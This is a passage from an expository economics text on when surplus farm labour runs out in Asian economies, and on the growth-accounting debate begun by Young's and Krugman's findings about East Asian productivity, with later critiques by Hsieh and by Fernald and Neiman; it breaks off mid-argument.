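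In Taiwan, real farm wages were fairly stable between 1961 and 1968 while productivity rose markedly, and Ranis puts the turning point in 1968. South Korean wages stayed relatively flat until the late 1970s, though Bai Moo-Ki, using a three-sector model, put the Korean turning point in the early 1970s. In both countries food prices stayed roughly constant relative to manufactures, which suggests farming improved fast enough to avoid the food shortage Lewis feared.

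Estimates of when Japan ran out of surplus labour differ by more than three decades. In Ranis's account, productivity pulled ahead of wages until about 1920, when the gap closed. Ryoshin Minami's 1973 book on the Japanese turning point dated it to around 1956. If Minami is right, Japan still had surplus labour through several more decades of industrial growth and the Second World War.

Ranis's method has weaknesses that could account for some of the disagreement. He had daily wages but yearly output, so he calculated annual wages by assuming 200 paid days a year in every country. His figures put Korean farm productivity in 1961 about 20 per cent below the annual wage, but the difference disappears if farm labourers found work on only 160 days. The trend over time is less sensitive to this assumption. But wages can lag behind output even in an ordinary competitive market, if farmers raise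 output mainly by adding fertiliser and machinery. The output added by an extra worker then falls relative to average output per worker, so employers have no reason to raise wages as fast as productivity.

### The dispute over China

Ranis says China "definitely" reached its turning point around 2000, when agriculture still employed half of its workers, compared with about 70 per cent in 1978. Zhang, Yang and Wang, in *China Has Reached the Lewis Turning Point* (2010), used wage surveys because they distrusted the official employment statistics. They found that real wages had been rising clearly since 2003, even in the slack season. Surplus workers should be easiest to hire when farms have little work, so if employers have to pay more even then, the reserve is probably running out.

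Das and N'Diaye of the International Monetary Fund put the date much later. In *Chronicle of a Decline Foretold* (2013), they projected labour supply and demand and expected China to reach the turning point between 2020 and 2025.

| Place | Ranis's date | Other proposed dates |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Late nineteenth century | |
| Japan | About 1920 | About 1956 (Minami) |
| Taiwan | 1968 | |
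| South Korea | Late 1970s | Early 1970s (Bai) |
| Thailand | Late 1990s | |
| China | About 2000 | By the 2000s (Zhang and colleagues); 2020–25 (Das and N'Diaye) |
| Java | Not by 1990 | |
| Bangladesh | Not yet in sight | |

Earlier in China's history, wages rose long before the surplus labour had gone. Hu shows that the real industrial wage was lower in every year from 1970 to 1978 than in 1952. In this period farmers could not legally look for other work, and the state took whatever the farms produced beyond their own needs. After 1978 farmers kept more of the harvest, and their incomes rose while the countryside still had an enormous reserve of labour. Restrictions on movement can also push wages up early, because factories run short of workers while farms still have too many.

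The division of income fits Lewis's model less well, because he expected the profit share to rise until the turning point. Gollin notes that Young found roughly constant shares for profits and wages in China between 1978 and 1997, and in the four smaller East Asian economies between 1960 and 1990. So wages must have kept up with output much better than the simple model allows. These countries may have had many people ready to leave low-paid work, but employers did not hire them at a wage that stayed fixed for decades.

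There may be no single date when surplus labour runs out and wages start to rise. Lewis assumed that everybody in the subsistence sector would leave for about the same wage, but spending in rural China in 2009 was about as unequal as spending in Nicaragua as a whole. The poorest villagers would take a factory job at a wage that their better-off neighbours would refuse, so employers who want more workers have to raise wages gradually. Wages therefore begin to rise long before the poorest regions run out of surplus workers.

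### Does growth use up surplus labour or create it?

All these dates are based on the assumption that the surplus existed at the start and that growth eventually absorbs it. Phenomenal World's *Against the Lewis Model* (2026) argues instead that labour has mostly gone from scarce to abundant over history, and that it is now abundant worldwide.

Part of the argument is about how people came to need wages. Giovanni Arrighi's 1970 study of Zimbabwe found that employers there were short of workers from 1903 to 1920. The Lewis model fitted only briefly, in the 1920s, after a long campaign of expropriation had left Africans with few ways to live without wages. In Brazil, mechanized farming pushed large numbers of peasants off good land from the 1960s on. Lewis knew about such policies and condemned them, but he treated surplus labour mainly as a result of crowding and population growth.

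The rest of the argument, which comes from Marx, is that when labour becomes scarce and wages rise, owners replace workers with machines, which creates a new surplus however slowly the population grows. Fast-growing developing countries soon moved towards industries that needed few workers, so many people who had left the land ended up in informal jobs in the cities. Labour was scarce in rich countries for about twenty-five years after the Second World War, but on this account that period was an exception. In the United States, the average wage of production workers nearly doubled between 1948 and 1979, then rose by only 11 per cent over the next four decades.

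In 1979 Lewis argued that surplus labour persisted because populations were growing by 3 per cent a year, too fast for any modern sector to absorb the extra workers. Faster population growth does delay the turning point, although the essay calls this explanation Malthusian. Population growth cannot explain flat American wages, however. Mechanization is a plausible reason why some countries industrialised without running short of labour.

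The evidence for a worldwide surplus is thinner. Weak unions, or employers with few competitors, can also hold wages down, and a poorly paid American with a full-time job is not surplus in Lewis's sense if the output lost when he leaves is worth about as much as he would add elsewhere. Farming, which was the largest reserve, fell from about 38 per cent of world employment in 2000 to 32 per cent in 2010. The essay also doesn't deal with South Korea or Taiwan, where wages began to rise quickly after decades of industrial growth. It makes a good case that growth does not automatically exhaust surplus labour, but not that growth never exhausts it.

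### Counting a move from farm to factory

Even if we knew exactly how many people moved, we would still have to decide how to count them. Take an economy with 60 farm workers who produce 1 unit each and 40 industrial workers who produce 4 each. Total output is 60 + 160 = 220. Ten people move from farms to industry, and industry buys enough equipment to keep its capital per worker constant. Output becomes 50 + 200 = 250, an increase of 13.6 per cent.

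Suppose that all capital is in industry and that the owners of capital receive 40 per cent of national income. Capital has grown by 25 per cent, from enough for 40 workers to enough for 50. An account for the whole economy credits capital with 0.4 × 25 = 10 percentage points of growth. The number of workers has not changed, so labour gets no credit. The remaining 3.6 points are TFP growth.

But nobody in this economy works more efficiently than before. A factory worker with the same equipment still produces 4 units, and a farmer still produces 1. In industry alone, output, capital and labour all grow by 25 per cent, so measured TFP growth there is zero.

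On this method, the TFP gain from moving a worker reflects the difference in pay between the sectors, which is much smaller than the difference in output per worker. Capital owners receive 88 of the original 220 units, which leaves 132 for workers. If farm workers earn the 1 unit they each produce, industrial workers share the other 72, or 1.8 each. Of the extra 30 units of output, the new equipment accounts for 0.25 × 88 = 22. The other 8 come from the ten people who moved, who now earn 1.8 instead of 1. Those 8 units are 3.6 per cent of 220, which gives the 3.6 points.

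If an accountant instead weights workers by their pay, the ten people now count for 1.8 units of labour each, so the labour input has grown by 8/132, or 6.1 per cent. At a weight of 0.6, this contributes 3.6 points, and TFP growth falls to zero.

| Method | Output growth, % | From capital | From labour | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, all workers count equally | 13.6 | 10.0 | 0 | 3.6 |
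| Whole economy, workers weighted by pay | 13.6 | 10.0 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Industry alone | 25.0 | 13.75 | 11.25 | 0 |

(Capital's share is 55 per cent within industry, because industry has all the capital but produces only part of the national income.)

The first method, which only counts workers, gives an even odder result when labour is surplus in the strictest sense. If the ten farmers had added nothing where they were, farm output would stay at 60 and total output would rise to 260, or by 18.2 per cent. Capital would again account for 10 points, and TFP growth would rise to 8.2. The more closely an economy fits the textbook picture of idle farm hands moving into factories, the higher its TFP growth by this method. A low TFP figure from this method is therefore evidence against a large gain from idle labour, unless something else was reducing productivity at the same time.

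None of these methods shows how far the investment depended on the workers. Suppose industry eventually doubles its capital. If workers keep arriving to use it, industry employs 80 people and total output reaches 340, 55 per cent above the starting level. If nobody moves, the same investment raises output by only 34 per cent, and output per unit of industrial capital falls by 27 per cent. Owners facing such a fall would probably have invested less. The account attributes most of the growth to capital, although the growth needed both the investment and the workers.

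### Growth accounts for China

Published accounts of China's growth differ partly because they draw these boundaries in different places. Young's *Gold into Base Metals* (2003) covers the non-agricultural economy between 1978 and 1998, so people who arrive from farms count as additional labour, as they do in the account for industry alone. Young also argues that Chinese firms understated inflation when they reported output, which exaggerated non-farm growth by 2.5 percentage points a year. After correcting for this, he finds TFP growth of 1.4 per cent a year, which he considers respectable but not outstanding.

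Xiaodong Zhu's *Understanding China's Growth* (2012) covers the whole economy from 1978 to 2007 and appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Income per person grew by 8.1 per cent a year, and Zhu attributes 78 per cent of this to TFP, although he puts TFP growth at only 3.2 per cent a year. The share is so large because he also attributes to TFP the growth from capital that people accumulate as rising productivity makes them richer. Zhu puts capital's share of income at one half, so in Solow's model each point of TFP growth supports two points of income growth, which accounts for 6.3 of the 8.1 points. Without this step, TFP would account for about two fifths of the growth, and the disagreement with Young would look much smaller.

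Bosworth and Collins, in *Accounting for Growth* (2008), estimate that China's output per worker grew by a little over 7 per cent a year between 1978 and 2004, with capital and TFP contributing about equally. Workers leaving agriculture, an effect they estimate separately, contributed 1.2 percentage points a year. Brandt, Hsieh and Zhu, in *Growth and Structural Transformation in China* (2008), also count workers who moved from state firms to other firms. They find that rising productivity in non-farm businesses outside the state sector was the main driver of growth, and that the exit from farming mattered less.

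A rough calculation gives about the same figure as Bosworth and Collins. The share of Chinese workers in agriculture fell by about 0.9 percentage points a year between 1978 and 2000. In the mid-1980s, about 60 per cent of workers were on farms, and non-farm workers produced about four times as much as farm workers, so the proportions were close to those in the example. Each percentage point of the workforce that moved would have raised national output by about 1.4 per cent, so the shift would have added roughly 1.2 percentage points a year to growth. If non-farm workers produced only twice as much after allowing for hours and schooling, the gain was closer to 0.6 points. In the example, 22 of the 30 extra units would appear under capital in a whole-economy account.

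## What did Young and Krugman find in East Asia?

About a decade before his study of China, Alwyn Young drew up growth accounts for Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. In *The Tyranny of Numbers*, Young (1994) concluded that output had grown at an almost unprecedented pace, but the use of labour and capital had also grown remarkably fast, and the remaining TFP growth was ordinary by post-war standards. Most economists at the time believed that productivity in these four economies, especially in their export factories, had risen extraordinarily fast. Young warned readers that the paper was intentionally boring. It contains no new theory, and almost all the work went into measuring the inputs.

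### What Young counted as inputs

In all four economies, the share of people who worked rose, and people stayed in school for longer. All except Hong Kong also invested a much larger share of their output.

| | Hong Kong | Singapore | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population at work, 1966 | 38% | 27% | 27% | 28% |
| Share of population at work, 1990 | 49% | 51% | 36% | 37% |
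| Workers with secondary schooling or more, 1966 | 27% | 16% | 27% | 26% |
| Workers with secondary schooling or more, 1990 | 71% | 66% | 75% | 68% |
| Investment as share of output, early | about 20% | 11% (1960) | 5% (early 1950s) | 10% (early 1950s) |
| Investment as share of output, at its height | about 20% | 47% (1984) | nearly 40% (1991) | 27% (1975) |

(The later figures for Hong Kong's workers are for 1991.)

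The share of people at work rose because birth rates fell and more women took jobs. This accounts for a large part of the growth in output per person in Singapore, which was 6.6 per cent a year, while output per worker grew by only 4.0 per cent. In the other three economies the difference was between 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points.

Young then adjusted the number of workers for their hours, sex, age and education, weighting each group by its pay. He left out hours for Taiwan because he had no consistent series. Better schooling added about 1 per cent a year to the growth of labour input in each economy. But in Singapore in the late 1960s, labour input grew by only 3.3 per cent a year while the number of workers grew by 5.4 per cent, because the workforce was shifting towards lower-paid groups. In the 1980s, as the workforce there got older and better educated, labour input grew by 6.6 per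 cent a year and the number of workers by 3.6 per cent.

Even counting the workers was difficult. Singapore's labour force survey estimated 1.28 million workers in 1989, but the census a year later counted 1.54 million. The survey takers had scaled up their sample using the previous census, which was badly out of date in such a fast-changing economy. Young therefore measured growth only between census years.

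To measure capital, Young added up past investment and subtracted wear and tear, separately for housing, other buildings, other structures, transport equipment and machinery. He weighted each type by what it has to earn each year. Suppose owners require a return of 10 per cent and prices are steady. With the depreciation rates from his 1992 study, a house worth $100 loses $1.30 a year and must earn $11.30, while a machine worth $100 loses $13.80 and must earn $23.80. A dollar of machinery therefore counts for about twice as much as a dollar of housing. This weighting raised the growth of capital by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points a year.

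The method requires a starting stock of capital, which nobody had measured. Young assumed that investment before the records began had grown at the same rate as in the first five years of the records. He then tried a starting stock of zero and one double his estimate. Average TFP growth changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan, and by up to 0.4 in South Korea, where the records before 1966 are shortest.

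### Why Young left out farming

For South Korea and Taiwan, Young measured only the economy outside agriculture, so people who left farms count as additional labour, as they do in the earlier example's account for industry alone. The total number of workers in South Korea grew by 2.8 per cent a year, but the number outside farming grew by 5.4 per cent. Leaving out agriculture lowers the growth of output per worker from 5.7 to 5.0 per cent a year in South Korea and from 5.5 to 4.9 per cent in Taiwan. Young measured the whole economy in Hong Kong and Singapore because they had hardly any farms.

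This choice also avoids the problem of measuring land. An earlier account by Christensen and Cummings, which covered the whole South Korean economy from 1960 to 1973, found TFP growth of 4.1 per cent a year. In their figures, land and farm inventories made up 68 per cent of all capital in 1959. Since land did not grow, total capital grew by only 3.4 per cent a year, even though equipment grew by 11.7 per cent and buildings other than housing by 15.6 per cent. This slow growth in total capital meant that much more of the growth in output was counted as TFP.

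Young thought that these older studies, if broken down by sector, would show extraordinary TFP growth in farming and little elsewhere. His own figures leave out any such gains in farming. Such gains may also have helped industry by keeping food cheap, as in Ranis and Fei's analysis.

### The four accounts

| Growth, per cent a year | Output | Capital | Number of workers | Labour input | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
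| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | −0.3 |
| South Korea, 1966–90, without farming | 10.4 | 13.7 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Taiwan, 1966–90, without farming | 9.1 | 12.3 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 1.9 |

(All figures come from the 1994 working paper.)

In Singapore, capital received 53 per cent of income and labour 47 per cent. Capital grew by 11.5 per cent, which contributed 0.53 × 11.5 = 6.1 points of output growth, and labour grew by 5.7 per cent, which contributed 0.47 × 5.7 = 2.7 points. The total of 8.8 points is slightly more than the 8.5 per cent by which output grew, so measured TFP fell.

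The paper gives several figures for Taiwan's TFP growth. Using Taiwan's official output statistics, Young first found growth of 2.4 per cent a year. But Taiwan's statisticians assumed that public employees became more productive every year, by about 4.4 per cent on Young's estimate, whereas most countries assume almost no such growth. When he applied the usual convention, TFP growth fell to 1.9 per cent, which is the figure in his summary and in the table above. Leaving out the public sector gives 2.1 per cent. *The tyranny of numbers* (Young 1995), the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, reaches the same general conclusion about the four economies.

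TFP growth changed a lot over the years these averages cover. Singapore's TFP grew by 3.9 per cent a year in the late 1960s, then fell by 1.6 per cent a year in the 1970s and 0.7 per cent a year in the 1980s. In South Korea and Taiwan, TFP grew faster towards the end of the period, by around 2.5 per cent a year in the 1980s. TFP in manufacturing grew by 2.9 per cent a year in South Korea but by only 1.5 per cent in Taiwan, where TFP grew faster in services.

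Young also calculated that TFP in Singapore's manufacturing fell by 1.0 per cent a year between 1970 and 1990, but he considered that number grossly inaccurate. Singapore had not corrected for price changes in at least 40 per cent of the industrial output in its index. The error could have overstated or understated TFP growth, since some of those prices were probably rising while those of electronics were falling.

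In these accounts, capital grew about twice as fast as labour, or faster, in all four economies. This differs from the simplest form of Lewis's process, in which employment keeps pace with capital. Output per unit of capital fell by roughly half over the period in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and by about a sixth in Hong Kong. Workers moved into modern jobs in enormous numbers, but not fast enough to prevent diminishing returns to capital.

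### How the four compare with other countries

Young compared his results with those of two studies that had used similar methods. In the rich countries, from around 1950 to 1973, TFP grew by 4.1 per cent a year in Japan, 3.7 in West Germany, 3.4 in Italy and 3.0 in France, all faster than in Hong Kong. It grew by 1.9 per cent in Britain and 1.4 in the United States. In Latin America, it grew by 2.0 per cent a year in Brazil between 1950 and 1980, and by 1.7 in Mexico, 1.2 in Chile and 1.0 in Argentina over periods beginning in 1940. Brazil's TFP growth therefore matched Taiwan's and exceeded South Korea's.

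The comparison supports Young's claim that such rates were not unusual. It doesn't show that they were poor, and Young wrote that they were not particularly low, except perhaps in Singapore. Several of the faster countries were rebuilding and catching up after a world war. The figures for rich countries also end in 1973, just before growth slowed in many of them, so a comparison over the same years would probably have made East Asia look better. In a companion paper, *Lessons from the East Asian NICs*, Young used simpler calculations on two international data sets and again found that the four economies were generally not far outside the normal range.

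Kim and Lau (1994), in *The Sources of Economic-Growth of the East-Asian Newly Industrialized Countries*, estimated the relationship between inputs and output statistically, whereas Young weighted capital and labour by their shares of income. They used data from the four East Asian economies and five rich countries (France, West Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States). Capital accounted for 48 to 72 per cent of growth in the East Asian economies, while technical progress was the largest source in the rich countries, at 46 to 71 per cent. Kim and Lau also found no sign that the technology of the two groups was converging.

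They could not reject the hypothesis that the East Asian economies had made no technical progress since the war. This is weaker than showing that there was none, because a test on a few decades of data can easily miss a modest rate of progress. Young's accounts show such a rate in three of the four economies. Both methods show that capital accumulation was very important, but they give different results for technical progress.

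### Hong Kong and Singapore

Young's earlier comparison of Hong Kong and Singapore gives the best idea of what the extra investment achieved. Both had been British trading ports, and their incomes rose at about the same pace, but Singapore invested far more. In his simplest calculations, which cover the early 1970s to 1990, Young attributes 35 per cent of Hong Kong's output growth to TFP, compared with −8 per cent of Singapore's.

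The return on capital fell accordingly. Young estimates that Singapore's return, after inflation, was about 40 per cent a year in 1969–70 and between 7 and 13 per cent for most of the 1980s. Hong Kong's return fluctuated but was still 22 per cent in 1985–86. By the mid-1980s Singapore needed about twice as much capital as Hong Kong for each dollar of output.

Hong Kong had started with a better-educated workforce. Its population rose from 600,000 in 1945 to more than 2.2 million by mid-1950, as people fled the civil war in China. In a 1954 survey, 57 per cent of the household heads who had arrived after the war had at least secondary education, compared with 21 per cent of those born in Hong Kong. Industrialists from Shanghai brought their technicians and foremen with them. The colonial government mostly left business alone, whereas Singapore's government compelled workers to save, offered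 foreign companies tax holidays and bought stakes in the industries it wanted to develop.

Robert Barro pointed out in a comment printed with Young's study that heavy investment should reduce the return on capital, but in the standard model it should not stop technical progress. Input mobilization would therefore explain Singapore's falling return on capital, but its lack of TFP growth needs a separate explanation.

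Young suggested that Singapore had changed industries too quickly. Firms' costs fall with practice, and Singapore kept moving to more advanced products before it had learned to make the old ones well. Between 1967 and 1986, employment shifted between its manufacturing industries about two and a half times as much as in Hong Kong. By 1983 Singapore was the world's largest exporter of disk drives, though it had made no computer parts in 1980. The account is plausible, but Krugman, the other discussant, noted that the study contained no positive evidence for it. An earlier thesis by Yuan Tsao had found no TFP growth even within most of Singapore's manufacturing industries. Young replied that the products within each industry had changed as well, and that evidence from individual factories could prove him wrong.

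Young also tested whether rapid change had made equipment obsolete, so that his figures included machines nobody used any more. Even if capital lost 30 per cent of its value every year, which he considered an upper limit, TFP would account for only 4 per cent of Singapore's growth. Krugman thought Singapore might have grown faster than its statistics showed. It imported goods worth more than its entire national output, many of them parts for its own exports, and this made it hard to measure how much value the country added.

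Tsao had concluded in 1982 that Singapore's TFP was not growing, but few economists believed her. According to the economists Fernald and Neiman, Young's studies made her conclusion the conventional view.

### Krugman's argument

Young's results reached a wide public through Krugman's article in *Foreign Affairs* in 1994. Krugman builds his case on Singapore, whose economy grew by 8.5 per cent a year between 1966 and 1990, three times as fast as the American one. His first step uses no growth accounting at all:

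- The employed share of the population almost doubled. It cannot double again.
- In 1966 more than half of all workers had no formal education, and by 1990 two thirds had completed secondary school. The next generation will not mostly have doctorates.
- Investment rose from 11 to more than 40 per cent of output. A share of 70 per cent would be ridiculous.

Singapore was therefore unlikely to repeat its past growth. This conclusion would hold even if Young's TFP estimate were off by a percentage point or two. Singapore's growth had already slowed, from 12.5 per cent a year in the late 1960s to 6.8 per cent in the 1980s, according to Young.

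In the second step, Krugman uses Young's accounts to argue that inputs explain all of Singapore's growth, which he says came from perspiration rather than inspiration. Better techniques would therefore not replace inputs as the source of growth when inputs grew more slowly. He extends the conclusion to the other three economies, writing that they had not raised employment, schooling and investment quite as much as Singapore but also showed "startlingly little evidence of improvements in efficiency".

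That goes further than Young's figures allow. In Solow's model, output per worker eventually grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by labour's share of income. On Young's figures, growth in output per worker would slow from 4.7 to 3.7 per cent a year in Hong Kong, from 4.5 to 2.7 per cent in Taiwan (outside farming) and from 5.0 to 2.4 per cent in South Korea. It would stop only in Singapore, which had no TFP growth. If South Korea and Taiwan could keep up their TFP growth of the 1980s, both would settle at about 3.5 per cent.

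Although Krugman compared East Asia's growth to the Soviet Union's, he expected the region to grow faster than the West for another decade and beyond, but more slowly than before. He thought that by 2010, predictions of Asian supremacy might look almost as silly as the 1960s predictions of Soviet industrial supremacy did by the Brezhnev years.

Krugman's precedent was the Soviet Union. In the 1950s its planners moved millions of people from farms to cities, brought millions of women into paid work, expanded education and put an ever larger share of industrial output into new factories. Many Western observers expected it to overtake the United States. Economists who studied its growth accounts found that the added inputs explained all of its growth, and they predicted a slowdown well before one was obvious. Krugman claimed that Singapore had grown in the same way and would meet the same limit.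 But Singapore was far richer than the Soviet Union had ever been, and he considered its economy relatively efficient all along, only short of capital and educated workers. He did not predict that it would collapse, and he pointed out that economists had not predicted the Soviet collapse from the growth accounts.

Krugman also cited capital flows as evidence. Several of these economies had begun to export capital, as one would expect if returns at home were falling. If their wages were low and their productivity was rapidly approaching Western levels, investors should have been sending money there instead. Singapore fits this pattern. According to Barro, it borrowed between 10 and 20 per cent of its output from abroad in the 1970s, when its return on capital was still high, and by 1989 it had a surplus of 8 per cent.

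Krugman treated the two largest Asian economies separately. Japan in the 1950s and 1960s had combined rapid input growth with rapid gains in efficiency, yet it slowed down too. If the trends of 1963 to 1973 had continued, its income per person would have passed the American level by 1985, but in 1992 it was 83 per cent of that level. China's efficiency had improved dramatically since 1978, when market reforms began, but most of its growth since 1964, before the Cultural Revolution, had come from inputs. Krugman guessed that part of the improvement was a one-time recovery from the disorder of Mao's last years, and thought growth of 7 per cent a year was more realistic than 10.

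Krugman also argued that if government planning and protection explained Asia's success, they should have produced unusual gains in efficiency, and he saw none. But policy could have raised growth without such gains by increasing inputs, as it did in Singapore, where the government was responsible for much of the rise in saving and investment.

### What the finding leaves untouched

The growth was still real. At Young's growth rates, income per person rose more than fourfold in Hong Kong and about fivefold in the other three economies in about 25 years. Sarel calculates that the average South Korean in 1990 was 638 per cent richer than his parents had been in 1960, while the average resident of a country outside Asia was 72 per cent richer.

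The source of growth affected how soon people could enjoy it. Barro's figures show that consumption per person in Singapore fell from 155 per cent of Hong Kong's in 1960 to 70 per cent in 1985, although the two cities had almost the same income. Over those twenty-five years, consumption per person grew by 2.8 per cent a year in Singapore and 5.9 per cent in Hong Kong. Singaporeans still consumed about twice as much in 1985 as in 1960, and their consumption grew by 7.2 per cent a year between 1985 and 1989, once investment had stopped rising.

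Young was pleased that ordinary economic theory could explain most of the growth once he had counted the inputs. But few poor countries have managed to raise one of those inputs, investment, from 5 or 10 per cent of output to 40. Singapore made wage earners save, whereas Lewis had expected the extra saving to come out of profits. Workers and employers each had to pay 5 per cent of wages into a state pension fund in 1955, and 25 per cent by 1984. Contributions reached 36 per cent of national saving in 1985. A growth account records the capital that this saving paid for, but it cannot explain why Singapore's government was able to impose it, or how South Korea and Taiwan raised their own investment so far.

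Better technique may also have encouraged investment. In his 1992 study, Young compared the growth of capital per worker with the growth of output per worker in 120 countries. In Singapore, 1 per cent more capital went with 0.39 per cent more output, roughly what capital's share of income would predict. In Hong Kong it went with 0.81 per cent more, which he took as a sign that capital there had followed improvements in technique, as in Solow's model. The figures for South Korea and Taiwan were 0.52 and 0.57, well above capital's share of income outside farming, which was about 30 per cent in both. By the same reasoning, some of the investment in those two economies would not have happened without rising TFP, although Young's accounts credit the resulting growth to capital.

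## Does the finding survive its critics?

Young's method was too detailed to repeat for many countries. Collins and Bosworth (1996), in *Economic Growth in East Asia*, applied a simpler one to 88 countries between 1960 and 1994, adding Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand to the usual East Asian cases. They too found that TFP had contributed surprisingly little to the region's growth, though its contribution was positive everywhere except the Philippines. East Asia had also avoided the sharp falls in TFP that other developing regions suffered. Hahn and Kim (2000), in *Sources of East Asian Growth*, likewise describe East Asian TFP growth as moderate compared with that of developed countries, but high and steady compared with that of other developing regions.

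Collins and Bosworth also explain why some earlier studies understated capital's contribution to growth. Those studies used the share of output invested as a stand-in for the growth of capital, but the two can differ widely. Suppose two countries each invest 30 per cent of output and lose 4 per cent of their capital a year to wear and tear. If capital is worth one and a half years' output in the first country and three years' output in the second, it grows by 16 per cent a year in the first but only 6 per cent in the second. A researcher comparing investment shares would treat capital growth in the two countries as identical, and would attribute the first country's extra output growth to productivity.

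But a larger sample doesn't help if the method is wrong. Park and Lau (2015) still divide the literature into a camp that credits productivity and one that credits accumulation. The most serious objections concern Young's capital figures, his treatment of cause and effect, and the production function behind his calculations.

### Measuring TFP from wages and returns

Young had to build his capital stocks out of decades of investment records. Chang-Tai Hsieh found a way to avoid them by using prices. All income goes either to workers or to the owners of capital, so

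Y = wL + rK

where w is the real wage and r is what a unit of capital earns in a year, after inflation. In growth rates, this becomes

gY = α(gr + gK) + (1−α)(gw + gL)

Moving the quantities of capital and labour to the left gives

gY − α gK − (1−α) gL = α gr + (1−α) gw

The left side is TFP growth as Young calculated it. The right side, which economists call the dual measure, is the average growth of the return to capital and of wages, weighted by their shares of income. If output grows faster than inputs, workers must be earning more per hour or capital owners more per machine. If an economy only accumulates capital, wages rise but the return on capital falls, and the weighted changes cancel out.

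The two sides always agree if both use the national accounts. The dual measure is informative only because Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia*, took wages and returns from other sources. He used wage surveys, and he estimated the cost of capital from interest rates, share prices and company accounts, allowing for depreciation and changes in the price of equipment. Fernald and Neiman set his averages beside the figures implied by Young's accounts:

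| Growth, per cent a year, about 1970–90 | Wages (Young's accounts) | Wages (market data) | Return to capital (Young's accounts) | Return to capital (market data) | TFP from quantities | TFP from prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Singapore | 1.8 | 3.1 | −3.0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| South Korea | 4.2 | 4.4 | −4.3 | −4.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Taiwan | 4.0 | 5.4 | −3.4 | −1.1 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

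In Hong Kong and South Korea the methods give similar results, so errors in measuring the capital stock can't explain Young's results there. South Korea's return to capital fell by about 4 per cent a year on both measures, so it more than halved in twenty years. This is good evidence of diminishing returns, and it comes from data Young did not use.

Taiwan's figure is less secure. If Hsieh is right, its TFP grew as fast as West Germany's did after the war. About 1.0 of the 1.6 points between his estimate and Young's comes from wages, where they differ only over which data to trust. Young later concluded that he had overstated labour's share of income in Taiwan, but he gave no corrected figure. Each reduction of ten percentage points in the share used would lower estimated TFP growth by roughly 0.7 points on either method, because capital grew much faster than labour and wages grew much faster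 than the return to capital.

### Did the return to capital fall in Singapore?

The largest gap between Young's and Hsieh's estimates is for Singapore, Krugman's main example. The return to capital there fell by nearly half in two decades according to Young's figures, but Hsieh found that it hardly changed. His three measures of the return gave TFP growth of 1.5 to 2.2 per cent a year. He concluded that Singapore's national accounts overstated investment, and that much of the capital Young counted therefore did not exist.

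According to *Is Anything Left of the Debate about the Sources of Growth* (Felipe and McCombie, 2023), Young replied to an early version of Hsieh's work that it left out taxes and contained computational errors, and that the two methods gave the same low TFP growth once these were corrected. Taxes matter because they change how much a machine must earn before tax to give investors the return they want. For a 6 per cent return after tax, it must earn 10 per cent before tax when the tax rate is 40 per cent, but only 6.7 per cent when the rate is 10 per cent. The return before tax can therefore fall by a third while interest rates stay the same. Hsieh answered that he lacked the information to adjust fully for taxes, but that the data he had for Singapore could not explain such a large gap.

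Fernald and Neiman think Hsieh measured the cost of capital for the wrong firms. Singapore's government favoured multinationals, public utilities and companies in which it owned shares. In the 1970s it lent to these firms at about 3 percentage points below the bank rate that Hsieh used. It also bought land at 1973 prices and leased it cheaply to industrialists, a subsidy that grew as land prices rose. Foreign manufacturers paid about 40 per cent of their income in tax in the early 1970s and less than 10 per cent by 1990, while other firms still paid about 30 per cent. Hsieh's interest rates are those that ordinary firms paid, so they don't reflect the growing advantages of the favoured ones.

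Young's estimate of the return to capital includes monopoly profits, because he divided all income that did not go to workers by the capital stock. Hsieh's estimate leaves these profits out. Workers received only about half of Singapore's income, although its mix of industries would normally give them about two thirds. Fernald and Neiman infer that monopoly profits made up roughly a quarter of national income and that these profits shrank relative to the capital stock.

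These differences explain most of the gap between Hsieh's return, which grows by 0.4 per cent a year, and Young's, which falls by 3.0 per cent. Tax cuts account for 0.9 points of the gap, the movement of capital to favoured firms for 0.5, and the relative decline of monopoly profits for 1.4. The remaining 0.6 points are unexplained.

Fernald and Neiman then estimate technical progress separately for the two kinds of firm. In favoured industries, which they take to be manufacturing, finance, utilities and transport, output grew by 9.6 per cent a year, capital by 13.1 and labour by 9.4. With a weight of 0.41 on capital, that leaves

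9.6 − 0.41 × 13.1 − 0.59 × 9.4 = −1.3 per cent

In the other industries, technical progress was 1.5 per cent a year. The average for the whole economy is −0.2 per cent, and it stays between −0.2 and 0.2 per cent under different assumptions. So Young's result holds for Singapore as a whole, while Hsieh's data point to technical progress among firms that got no special help.

The calculation is rough because it assigns whole industries to one group or the other and borrows capital shares from Europe and the United States. It also does not settle the argument over wages, which accounts for 0.7 of the 2.3 percentage points between the two TFP estimates. Young doubted Hsieh's wage data, in which total pay rises from 25 to 37 per cent of national output, well below the share in the official accounts. But accepting Hsieh's wage growth in full would raise Young's figure only from −0.5 to about 0.2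 per cent.

A decline in technology is still strange in the industries that received most of the foreign investment. Subsidies may have encouraged firms to expand past their most efficient size. Singapore may also have moved to new products before it had mastered the old ones, as Young suggested, but Fernald and Neiman cite evidence that it did not take up mobile phones and personal computers any faster than Hong Kong.

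### Did productivity bring the capital?

Growth accounts credit capital with growth even when people invested only because better techniques had made them richer. Peter Klenow and Andrés Rodríguez-Clare (1997) dealt with this by asking whether capital had grown faster than output. To get their version of the account, divide both sides of the production function by Y^α and solve for output per worker:

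Y/L = A^(1/(1−α)) × (K/Y)^(α/(1−α))

In growth rates,

growth of output per worker = gA/(1−α) + [α/(1−α)] × (gK − gY)

Capital now gets credit only for a rise in the ratio of capital to output. TFP gets credit for the rest of the capital, on the grounds that it would have followed from higher productivity anyway. Improvements in the workforce add a separate term. Zhu took much the same step for China, and it has a large effect on Young's 1994 figures too:

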